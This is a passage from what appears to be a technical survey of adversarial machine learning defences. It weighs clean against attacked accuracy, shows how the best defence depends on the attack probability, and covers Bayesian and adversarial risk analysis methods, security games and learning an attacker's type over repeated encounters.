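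TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, minimises the clean loss plus a penalty for changes in the network's output when an attacker alters the input. The penalty's weight plays a role like p's. They tried ten weights on CIFAR-10, and both accuracies moved as expected. The table shows which of the ten weights did best for each p, based on their results and assuming equal costs.

| Attack probability p | Best penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
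|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.27 to 0.34 | 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.34 to 0.49 | 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 0.49 to 0.61 | 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 0.61 to 0.75 | 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The best weight on the TRADES penalty rises with the attack probability p but does not equal it. In the formula for expected error, the weight on the boundary error can never exceed 1, however harmful attacks are. The TRADES penalty is a smooth substitute for that error and has a different scale, so a weight of 5 can be reasonable, but it does not directly give the attack probability.

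In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used penalty weights of 1 and 6 on a larger network. The higher weight lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under attack from 48.9% to 56.4%. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, the higher weight is better only when more than about a third of inputs are attacks.

### Choosing a network at random

Few defences for neural networks include p explicitly. One that does is MTDeep, which keeps several networks and picks one at random for each input. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, modelled this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The user is an adversary with probability p and legitimate otherwise. The defender commits to a probability x_n for each network n, and the adversary observes these probabilities and picks the attack u that causes the most errors on average. The defender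 chooses the x_n to maximise

(1 − p) × (sum over n of x_n × clean accuracy of n) + p × (sum over n of x_n × accuracy of n under attack u)

Against the adversary alone, the game is zero-sum. Legitimate users are what stops the defender from caring only about attacks.

Sengupta and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network (RNN) on 50,000 MNIST digits. They designed one attack for each network and tested each attack against all three networks on 10,000 test digits. The CNN classified 11.6% of digits correctly under the attack designed for it, but 74.7% under the attack designed for the RNN. Randomising among the networks helps because no single attack works equally well against all of them.

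They report the best mix at p = 0 and p = 1. Solving the same problem for values of p between them gives three bands, much like those in the app store.

| Attack probability p | CNN | MLP | RNN | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 11.6% |
| 0.016 to 0.060 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 98.8% | 28.7% |
| Above 0.060 | 27% | 6% | 67% | 98.8% | 29.2% |

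A defender who expects 6% of inputs to be attacks should therefore use the same mix of networks as one who expects every input to be an attack. The three networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so mixing them barely affects legitimate users. The mix still misclassifies about 71% of attacked digits. Choosing among the networks uniformly at random raises this to about 76%, because it uses the weak MLP too often.

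They repeated the experiment with six well-known networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At p = 0, the defender uses only the most accurate network, ResNet-152, with a clean accuracy of 95.5%. Their payoffs imply that mixing becomes worthwhile when p reaches about 5%. At p = 1, the best mix uses four networks and classifies 42% of attacked images correctly, compared with at most 22% for any single network. Its clean accuracy is about 92%, so in this experiment the protection does reduce accuracy for legitimate users.

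MTDeep can also randomise among adversarially trained networks. For MNIST, the published payoffs imply an error rate under attack of about 16% for the best mix of networks and 20% for the best single network. The paper's text gives 24% for the mix, which doesn't match its payoffs. The error rates for the strongest attack come from only 20 images of digits, so the mix's advantage is uncertain.

The game's main weakness is its short list of attacks, each designed to fool one network. An adversary who knows all the networks could look for a change that fools several at once, and the equilibrium gives no protection against an attack that isn't on the list.

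Making the networks less alike would help. *EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of game for small devices such as smart cameras, and trains the networks to respond differently to small changes in the input. It reports an accuracy gain of about 43% against attackers who cannot see inside the networks.

### A non-zero-sum attacker

Adversarial training is also zero-sum in a more technical sense. Both sides should care about errors, but an error either happens or doesn't, which gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. The defender therefore minimises a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error, and the attacker maximises the same loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is sound for the defender, because lowering an upper bound on the error limits the error, but not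 for the attacker, because raising the bound doesn't guarantee more errors.

Suppose a network sorts inputs into ten categories. One change to an input gives all ten nearly equal probability, with the correct category slightly highest. Another splits nearly all the probability between the correct category and a wrong one, with the wrong one slightly higher. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so an attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change and causes no error.

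The new method has the attacker maximise the margin, the amount by which the best wrong answer outscores the correct one, instead of the usual loss. The defender still minimises the usual loss, so the two objectives are no longer exact opposites. The table compares the new method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using ten-step attacks during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, best version | Attacked accuracy, end of training |
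|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| Non-zero-sum | 85.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |

With standard training, attacked accuracy peaks and then declines, a problem called robust overfitting. The new method almost eliminates this decline. However, the gain is modest compared with standard training stopped at its peak. Clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher, but accuracy under this attack is 1 point lower.

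The margin is also useful for testing. Robey and colleagues used it to attack nine leading robust networks and measured accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes far more computation.

The new objective makes the attacker more competent but no more realistic. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer's spammer, this attacker still wants only to cause errors, and it still attacks every input with the same budget ε.

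### Between the average and the worst case

Other methods keep the budget but assume a weaker attacker. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed probabilistic robustness, which requires the network to be right for all but a small fraction ρ of the possible changes to an input. During training, the algorithm draws changes at random and minimises the average loss over the worst of them.

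Two earlier approaches also lie between the average and the worst case. One replaces the maximum loss with a norm of the losses, and the other with a "soft maximum" that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Both have a parameter that moves the objective towards the worst case, but unlike ρ, which is a fraction of changes, that parameter has no simple interpretation.

For a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, the 2022 paper proves that the loss of accuracy from probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of features grows, for any ρ above zero. At ρ = 0 the loss remains, so almost all of it comes from protecting against a tiny fraction of changes.

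Those are the changes an adaptive attacker looks for. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the new method had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, close to the 94.4% of ordinary training. It classified 88.6% of images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, a higher share than any alternative. Against an attacker who searched for the worst change, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for DALE, a form of adversarial training with a clean accuracy of 84.8%.

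Random changes are a model of non-adaptive attackers, or of bad weather and cheap cameras. With both kinds of attacker, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × clean loss + p × (1 − s) × loss on random changes + p × s × loss on the worst change

Both networks classify randomly changed images almost as accurately as clean ones, so the choice between them depends on p × s, the share of inputs from adaptive attackers. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is better only when that share is above about 15%.

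### What robustness costs now

Papers on robust networks often omit the accuracy an ordinary network would have had. Bunzel collected this figure for 186 adversarially trained networks, published between 2018 and 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The table gives the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The last column covers all robust networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

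| Benchmark | Best ordinary network | Ten most robust networks | Gap | Average gap, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 74.9% | 21.2 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 77.9% | 13.1 points | 8.5 points |

The best ordinary network is a demanding benchmark, since it may have a newer design or more training data. Comparing networks of the same design better isolates the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a gap of 2 points as an insurance premium, but that 10 points could make a network unusable. Like a buyer of insurance, the company would also want to know how likely the loss is.

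Better training methods can reduce how much clean accuracy a defender gives up for robustness. On CIFAR-100, a new loss function in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) improved on TRADES by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in attacked accuracy, so a defender should prefer it to TRADES whatever the value of p.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, questioned whether every training image needs the same perturbation budget. They identified the images that an attacker could push across a decision boundary with a tenth of the usual budget. Shrinking the changes to these images during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Shrinking the changes to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Part of the loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from training against strong attacks on images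 where doing so adds almost no robustness.

### When nobody knows how common attacks are

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that p is unknowable. Attackers don't identify themselves, and last year's rate is a poor guide if someone publishes an easy attack tomorrow. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every allowed attack, not just the known ones, which doesn't require an estimate of p. They traced this approach to the statistician Abraham Wald.

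The two networks from *VanillaBench* show the strength of this reply. Compared with choosing the other network, a defender who chooses the ordinary one loses 75 points of accuracy if every input is an attack, while a defender who chooses the robust one loses only 6 points if nobody attacks. A defender who doesn't know p and wants to limit the largest possible regret should choose the robust network.

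But few defenders are that ignorant. If all errors are equally harmful, they need to know only whether p is above or below about 7%. The operator of a service that sorts holiday photographs can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of its inputs are attacks, and for any p in that range the robust network loses at least 5 points of accuracy. If missed attacks are very harmful, the switching point can fall to a few attacks per 100,000 inputs, which makes the case for worst-case training much stronger. Defenders can also take a middle course by using Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the unknown quantities.

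The worst-case guarantee covers only changes within ε, which the defender has to choose, and only the inputs on which the network withstands every such change. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network, those are at most about three-quarters of inputs.

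## How should a defender choose when the attacker's utility is unknown?

In the earlier examples, the app store knew exactly how much a ban would hurt a malicious developer, but a real store would have to guess. The developer might lose 4 units of utility if opening a new account is easy, or 10 if the ban keeps them out.

Suppose the store considers only these two values of c_d. As before, it receives 200 malicious apps and 800 legitimate ones, a false alarm costs it 2, and each detection gains it 4 whatever the developer loses. The store announces its detection probabilities in advance. The table gives its total loss under three possible defences. (As before, the actual probabilities are a hair higher, to break ties.)

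| Detection probabilities for rewards 1, 2, 3 | Loss if c_d = 4 | Loss if c_d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 360 | 360 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.35 | 408 | 288 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 504 | 264 |

A store that guards against the worst case chooses the strictest defence, because its loss then never exceeds 360. A store that thinks both values are equally likely can average the two columns. The average losses are 360, 348 and 384, so it chooses the middle defence, which has the lowest. This is the Bayesian approach described earlier, which assigns a probability to each attacker type.

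Adversarial risk analysis also puts probabilities on the attacker's utility, but it treats the attacker's beliefs as unknown too. The defender simulates many possible attackers, works out what each would do, and uses the results as a forecast. Treating beliefs as unknown makes no difference in the app store, where developers know the detection probabilities, but it matters when attackers have to guess how the defence works.

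In a standard Bayesian game, the players' prior probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that the attacker knows what the defender believes about attackers, the defender knows that the attacker knows this, and so on. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this assumption is hard to justify in security, where both sides hide information. Adversarial risk analysis does not look for an equilibrium and advises only the defender.

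### Simulating the spammer

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, applied the method to the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. The filter in that game adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails x that the spammer would turn into the received email, x'. Naveiro and colleagues don't assume that the filter's owner knows which ones these are, so they weight each x by the probability that the spammer turns it into x':

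flag x' when sum over x of [P(x | attack) × P(spammer turns x into x')] > [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_miss] × P(x' | legitimate)

As before, the sum includes x' itself. Past data supply everything except the probability that the spammer turns x into x'. To estimate it for a given x, the defender takes four steps:

1. Draw a possible spammer at random: the gain from a delivered email, the loss from a blocked one, the cost of adding a word, the attitude to risk, and the believed chance of detection for each version of the email.
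2. Calculate this spammer's expected utility for every possible change to x, including no change, and pick the best.
3. Repeat many times (1,000 in the main timing tests) and count how often each change comes out best.
4. Use these frequencies as the probabilities in the rule above.

In the experiment, the spammer gained 5 from a delivered message, lost 5 from a blocked one and lost 0.5 for each word added. The utility of a net payoff m was exp(0.5 × m), which makes the spammer risk-seeking. If this spammer expects a 90% chance of detection, adding a word is worthwhile if it lowers that chance below about 87%. If the chance starts at 50%, the word must lower it below about 36%, and an email with less than a 22% chance of detection isn't worth changing. A risk-neutral spammer would add a word whenever it cuts the chance of detection by more than 5 percentage points. The spammer's attitude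 to risk therefore affects which emails the filter should treat as possibly altered.

To see how the frequencies enter the decision, suppose that 40% of email is spam and both errors are equally costly. An email arrives containing the word "meeting". Its exact combination of words has a probability of 0.005 among legitimate emails and 0.001 among unaltered spam, so an ordinary filter lets it through. Without "meeting", however, it would be a common kind of spam, with a probability of 0.02. If simulated spammers add the word to that spam in 620 of 1,000 draws, and leave an email that already contains it alone in 900, the left side of the rule is

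0.02 × 0.62 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0133

This assumes that no other word in the email could be the added one. The right side is 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075, so the filter flags the email.

### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each one contained. They trained on three-quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each message and knew the true detection probability, which the filter had to estimate.

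The filter's owner did not know the spammer's exact utility but had good estimates of it. The distributions for the gain and the loss had the right averages and very little spread. The owner assumed that the cost of a word and the risk parameter each lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value of both was 0.5. The spread of the spammer's belief about detection was adjustable, with a standard deviation of about 3 to 27 percentage points for a belief centred on 50%.

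Accuracy fell as the spread increased but stayed above 0.9. The table gives results for one fairly small spread, with both errors weighted equally. The figures for unaltered email come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

| Filter | Test email | Accuracy | Legitimate email flagged | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unaltered | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | Up to one word added to spam | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
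| Adversarial risk analysis | Up to one word added to spam | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

(Both papers print 68% for the legitimate email that naive Bayes flags, but only 6.8% is consistent with its accuracy.)

The new filter did better on altered email than naive Bayes did on unaltered email, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. Spammers can add words so easily here that, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game, an email that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

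That inference could backfire with real spam, because some spammers never adapt. Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter only against the adaptive spammer and suggested non-adaptive attacks as an extension. A simple way to include them would be to multiply the simulated frequencies by the adaptive share, s, and add 1 − s to the frequency of leaving an email alone.

With two added words, the method still beat naive Bayes on three collections of email. On Enron messages, its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 53.4% for naive Bayes, which missed every spam message. But it still flagged 13% of legitimate Enron messages, which is far too many for office email.

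### When the guesses are wrong

The filter's distributions were centred on the truth, so Naveiro and colleagues also tested spammers whose beliefs about detection differed from those assumed. Accuracy stayed above 0.89 when they drew the beliefs from the same family of distributions that the filter used, and above 0.87 when they shifted each belief by a uniformly distributed random amount.

They compared this with a common-knowledge filter, which treats the assumed belief as exact. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the new filter performed about as well with a small spread, but worse with a large one because it allowed for beliefs the spammer did not hold. When the spammer's beliefs were far from the assumed ones, the new filter performed better.

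So overstating uncertainty hurts the defender, but only moderately in these tests. However, the tests changed only the spammer's beliefs, not the average gain or the cost of a word, and the spammer never used a kind of attack that the filter's owner had left out.

### Objections to adversarial risk analysis

One objection is that the distributions are themselves guesses. A defender who doesn't know what spam is worth to a spammer may have no better idea of the variance of that value. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) gives an example in which a company chooses between anomaly detection, staff training and random audits to protect itself from malicious employees. The defender's intuitive guesses about which attack to expect led to one recommendation and simulating the employee's decision led to another, but the simulation also relied on guesses about the employee's utilities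 and beliefs.

The usual reply is that a fixed value is also a guess, one that allows for no uncertainty. Breaking the forecast into the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs also makes it easier to criticise. For example, a fraud investigator may know what stolen card numbers sell for but not how often a thief will choose a payment of €700. The guesses may still be inaccurate, and Joshi and colleagues wrote that a robustness analysis for such inputs was necessary but had yet to be developed.

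The spammer's belief about detection raises a different problem. It depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's owner expects spammers to do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the owner thinks the spammer believes, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution there. In their experiment they stopped almost immediately, centring the spammer's belief on the filter's own estimate of the probability that the email was spam. This cut-off is practical and has no deeper justification, but a defender can add another level and check whether the recommended defence changes.

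Computation is the most concrete difficulty. If a spammer can add or remove any of 54 words, each email has about 18 quadrillion possible originals, and each original needs its own simulation. If the spammer can add only one word, there are at most 55. Naveiro and colleagues also tried simulating only a random sample of the originals, and stopping as soon as an email was clearly over the threshold. Sampling half of the originals lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% and typically halved the time. Sampling a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%, and the filter missed 37% of spam. Splitting the work among 16 processor cores made the process almost five times faster.

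### A version for larger systems

The spam filter needs a model of how often each kind of email occurs, which many modern classifiers do not provide. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement. Its method generates plausible programs or emails, simulates what an attacker would do to each, and keeps those whose attacked versions are close to the input the defender received. The classifier then averages its answers over these possible originals.

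They tested it on software described by 76 yes-or-no features, which a standard classifier labelled as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware. The classifier's accuracy was 68% on unaltered programs and 52% when the attacker could change one feature. Modelling the attacker raised accuracy under attack to 66%. Treating every possible one-feature change as equally likely gave no improvement over 52%, so the gain depended on predicting which change the attacker would prefer. The simulated attacker again matched the centre of the defender's distributions, so 66% is optimistic.

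Even this method is too slow for images, which have far more features. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues moved the simulations to the training stage. They trained the network on altered images, as in adversarial training, but varied the size and number of the attacker's steps at random and added noise. Because the attacker may not know the network's exact parameters, they trained several slightly different networks and combined their predictions. Classifying a new image is fast because it requires no simulated attacks. On handwritten digits, this defence was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under two standard attacks.

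The faster version leaves out much of the attacker's utility. Its random step sizes represent uncertainty about how someone will attack, but it doesn't include the utility an attacker loses by changing a word or getting caught. The simulated attacker only looks for errors, as in ordinary adversarial training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models attacks as random changes to the input, with a distribution that represents the defender's uncertainty. Adversarial training is a limiting case of this model.

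### Guarding against a range of payoffs

A defender who distrusts all these distributions can instead specify just a range for each payoff. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets, such as airport terminals. The probability that a guard covers a target works much like a detection probability.

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) models an attacker who observes the coverage probabilities and picks the best target, and a defender who knows only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs. Suppose one guard covers three targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an attack on a covered target earns the attacker nothing.

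| Target | Attacker's gain if uncovered | Coverage | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 14 | 0.5 | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| B | 9 to 11 | 0.4 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| C | 4 to 5 | 0.1 | 3.6 to 4.5 |

The attacker can expect at least 5.4 from target B. Target C is worth at most 4.5, so no rational attacker whose utilities fall within these intervals will choose it. Target A could be worth up to 7, so the defender has to allow for an attack on either A or B. The defender then looks for the coverage that gives the best result in the worse of these two cases. This is less pessimistic than preparing for an attack on any target, and it leaves more protection for the plausible targets.

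The method is also fast, solving games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300. Kiekintveld and colleagues then tested it on games whose payoffs followed known distributions, converting each distribution to an interval around its mean. Intervals gave the best results when the payoffs were uniformly distributed, but a slower method that sampled thousands of attacker types did slightly better with bell-shaped distributions. Treating the mean as exact did badly in every case. The results depended on the width of the intervals, and the researchers chose the best of eight settings for each comparison, so a defender who cannot run such tests should expect somewhat worse results.

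Guarding against the whole interval made the defender slightly worse off when the attacker's payoffs were exactly as expected.

Misjudging the attacker's utility is more dangerous when there are several defenders. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) found that small errors in the attacker's utility can change the defenders' payoffs dramatically, and that robust solutions can leave the defenders substantially better off. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends payoff intervals to games with several moves, without making the optimisation problem much larger.

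### Attackers who do not choose the best option

An attacker may also have the utility the defender assumed but fail to maximise it. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) assumed that an attacker might choose any option within a certain margin of the best one, and protected the defender against the most harmful of these choices. They also allowed for attackers' tendency to believe that guards are spread evenly, by modelling the attacker's perception as a weighted average of the defender's actual strategy and a uniform one.

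They tested several strategies on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in total. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, and the participant chose a door to rob. Participants earned or lost 15 cents per point. The table shows the pirates' average payoffs in one setting, where participants saw the exact probability of meeting a guard at each door.

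| Pirates' strategy | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal against a perfect maximiser | 0.39 | −2.19 |
| Robust, margin of 2.5 points | −0.30 | −0.33 |

The "optimal" strategy did worse than maximin, which assumes participants will make the most harmful choice and guarantees a payoff of at least −1.63 here. The "optimal" strategy relied on participants choosing one particular door, but only one in eight did. Other doors were almost as attractive to participants but much worse for the pirates.

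Pita and colleagues designed three of their four sets of payoffs, including this one, so that small deviations by the attacker would hurt the defender, which favoured the robust strategy. In another of the three, however, the optimal strategy significantly outperformed the robust ones when participants knew the probabilities. The researchers later found a robust version that did slightly better (−1.35 against −1.5), but only by trying a different weight for the participants' misperception. In the fourth set, which was zero-sum, the margin made no difference because any mistake by the attacker could only help the defender.

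The size of the margin is also an assumption about attackers. The method gives the standard optimal strategy when the margin is zero and there is no misperception, and it becomes maximin when the margin is more than twice the attacker's largest possible payoff. Pita and colleagues chose a margin of 2.5 partly because the resulting strategy differed from both.

### Finding where the recommendation changes

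Whichever method the defender uses, some number will be a guess. A sensitivity analysis tests whether that guess changes which defence is best. The defender picks one uncertain parameter, sets a plausible range for it, and recalculates the best defence at points across that range. Where the recommendation switches from one defence to another, the two have the same expected loss, so the defender can find the exact switching point by setting their expected losses equal.

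In the app store, let b be the probability that c_d is 4 rather than 10. From the table at the start of the section, the expected losses are

strict: 360

middle: 288 + 120 × b

mild: 264 + 240 × b

The mild and middle defences are equally good when 264 + 240 × b = 288 + 120 × b, so b = 0.2. The middle and strict defences are equally good at b = 0.6. If a store's experts give estimates of b between 0.3 and 0.5, it can use the middle defence without settling on an exact value. If their estimates range from 0.5 to 0.7, they will disagree about whether the middle or strict defence is better, but the worse of the two costs at most 12 units more.

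The defender should then vary other parameters, preferably in combination, because varying b alone can miss changes in which defence is best. If a false alarm costs the store 3 instead of 2, the switching points move from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.9. A store that was confident in the strict defence at b = 0.8 should now prefer the middle one.

The same calculation works for a single email. In the "meeting" example, the filter's decision changes when 0.02 × f + 0.0009 = 0.0075, where f is how often simulated spammers add the word. This gives f = 0.33, and the simulated value was 0.62, so the spammer's utility could differ considerably from the assumed one without changing the decision. Filters handle thousands of emails, so their owners would look at how many decisions change and at the resulting errors.

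Defenders can treat a choice between whole models in the same way. Joshi and colleagues considered one model in which a malicious employee acts alone and another in which colleagues may block the attack. They gave the first a probability of 30% and recommended staff training. The expected utilities they report are:

| Defence | Employee acts alone | Colleagues may block the attack |
|---|---|---|
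| Anomaly detection | 8.8 | −7.21 |
| Staff training | −10.65 | 14.36 |

The figures in the last column contain an error that reverses the recommendation. One step in their calculation gives −36.04 as the average of three outcomes worth −88, −75.25 and −63.5, which is impossible. With the error, the company should switch to anomaly detection if the first model has a probability above 53%, which makes the recommendation look fairly safe. Recalculating from the paper's own probabilities brings the switching point below 30% and makes anomaly detection the better choice.

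Varying the parameters of an attacker model will not reveal an attack that the model omits. A defender can add attacks to the attacker model and rerun the analysis, or test the finished defence against a wider set of attacks than the one used to design it. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) provides a statistical method for the second option, which uses the training data to bound a trained model's risk under a chosen set of attacks. This set may differ from the one used in training, and the defender selects the confidence level at which the bounds hold.

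## Can a defender learn the attacker's type from repeated encounters?

An app store that doesn't know how much a ban would hurt malicious developers could watch how they respond to its defence over many months. Repeated encounters give a defender evidence about the attacker's type, but they also give the attacker a reason to disguise it.

### Updating beliefs after an attack

Suppose a defender believes that an attacker has a 20% chance of being adaptive. In each encounter, an adaptive attacker makes a certain attack with probability 0.6, and a non-adaptive one makes it with probability 0.2. If the defender sees the attack, Bayes' theorem gives

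P(adaptive | attack) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 3/7

or about 43%. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. An adaptive attacker makes this attack three times as often, so each sighting triples the odds that the attacker is adaptive, from 1:4 to 3:4, then 9:4 and 27:4. After three sightings in a row, the probability is 87%. A chatbot provider that ends a session after several suspicious requests relies on similar reasoning.

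If the attack does not come, the probability falls to 1/9, or about 11%. The defender expects to see the attack 28% of the time, so the average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.28 × 3/7 + 0.72 × 1/9 = 0.2. This average always equals the old belief.

This calculation assumes that the adaptive attacker ignores the defender's learning. An adaptive attacker who instead made the attack with probability 0.2 would look just like a non-adaptive one, and the defender's belief would stay at 20%. But the attacker would then have to pass up the attack in many encounters where it was the better choice.

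### Exploiting a weakness or hiding it

In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when a player benefits from hiding private information. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes their model, a zero-sum game that two players repeat many times. One player knows which version of the game they are playing, and the other knows only how likely each version is. After every round, each sees what the other did.

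One of Renault's examples can describe a company with a mail server and a file server. An intruder knows of a weakness in one of them, and the company thinks each is equally likely to be the weak one. Every night, the intruder attacks one server and the company monitors one. If the intruder attacks the weak server while the company is monitoring the other, the intruder gains 1 and the company loses 1. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. The logs record which server the intruder attacked, but the company finds out only much later whether an attack succeeded.

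If there were only one night, the intruder should attack the weak server and would succeed half the time. But the company would then know which server to monitor, and the intruder would gain nothing more on later nights. The intruder can instead choose a server at random every night, as someone who didn't know which was weak might do. This wastes half the attacks and yields only 1/4 per night, but the company learns nothing from the logs. Over 100 nights, exploiting the weakness immediately yields an expected total of 0.5, and hiding it yields 25. An intruder who hides it for 99 nights and exploits it on the last can expect 25.25.

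Let b be the probability the company gives to the mail server being the weak one, and let u(b) be the value of a single night's game if the intruder ignores the secret. In the server example, u(b) = b × (1 − b). Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run average gain of an informed player who maximises is the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, the envelope looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. Because u is already concave in this example, the intruder can do no better in the long run than hide the secret completely.

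Where the envelope lies above the curve, the intruder gains by revealing part of the secret. By letting the attack depend partly on the secret, the intruder can move the company's belief from b to one of two other values that average to b. The intruder's average gain then lies on the straight line between the points on the curve at those two beliefs. The intruder cannot do better than the envelope because beliefs cannot keep moving forever. Once they settle, the intruder must act almost as if there were no secret, and gains no more than u at the final belief.

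Renault also gives a limit on how much more the intruder can gain over a finite number of nights, T. In the server example, the intruder's average gain is at most 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.35 for 100 nights and 0.26 for 10,000.

The company does not need to know the intruder's strategy to achieve this. For each server, it can count the nights on which the intruder attacked while the server was unmonitored. It can then choose which server to monitor so that, in the long run, neither count exceeds a quarter of all nights. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that this is possible whatever the intruder does.

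The intruder has less reason to hide what it knows if that knowledge soon goes out of date. If the weakness moves to a random server every night, the intruder can exploit it every time and gain 1/2. If the weakness stays where it was with probability 2/3, the intruder's long-run gain is 0.4.

### Revealing part of the secret

Another of Renault's examples has a more surprising solution. Suppose a bank faces one fraudster, who is equally likely to be a card thief or an account thief. Each type has a method that suits it. Every day, the bank chooses one of three defences and loses whatever the fraudster gains.

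| Bank's defence | Card thief's gain | Account thief's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Built for card thieves | 0 | 4 |
| Built for account thieves | 4 | 0 |
| General review | 2 with the card method, −2 with the account method | −2 with the card method, 2 with the account method |

A fraudster who always uses the method that suits their type soon faces the defence built for that type and gains nothing. A fraudster who chooses a method independently of their type also gains nothing, because the bank can use the general review to hold the average gain to zero.

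The fraudster's best strategy is to choose a method once, picking the suitable one with probability 3/4, and keep using it. If the bank sees the card method, it puts the chance that it faces a card thief at 75%. On average, the bank then loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 with the defence built for card thieves, 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 with the general review, and 3 with the defence built for account thieves. The fraudster can therefore expect to gain 1 per day.

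A bank that updated its beliefs perfectly would still lose this amount, because the fraudster controls how much the bank can learn. However, the result applies to a zero-sum game against one patient opponent whose type never changes, while most defenders face a stream of different attackers.

### Regret in security games

A defender who faces a stream of attackers can try to learn a good defence without assigning a probability to each type. The usual measure of success is regret:

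regret = total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight − expected total payoff of the learning method

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The defender eventually does about as well as if it had known from the start which attackers would come.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to security games with n targets. The defender knows the payoffs of k possible attacker types but not which type will come next, and an adversary fixes the order of types in advance. In each round, the defender commits to coverage probabilities, and an attacker observes them and picks its best target. The best fixed strategy in hindsight takes into account how each attacker would have responded to it, so it is the best strategy against the attackers who came, rather than against the targets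 they attacked.

The defender has infinitely many strategies, and a tiny change in coverage can make an attacker switch targets. But the possible coverages divide into regions within which each type always picks the same target. Within a region, the defender's payoff is linear in coverage, so the best coverage is at, or very near, a corner of the region. The defender therefore needs to consider only a finite number of strategies, and a standard learning algorithm can gradually favour those that would have done well in past encounters.

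With payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most proportional to

√(T × n² × k × log(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack

T^(2/3) × n × k × log^(1/3)(nk) if the defender sees only which target the attacker chose

In the second case, the defender splits time into blocks and uses a few randomly chosen rounds in each block to test coverages that different attacker types respond to differently. It uses the attacked targets to estimate how common each type is, and then how well every other coverage would have done.

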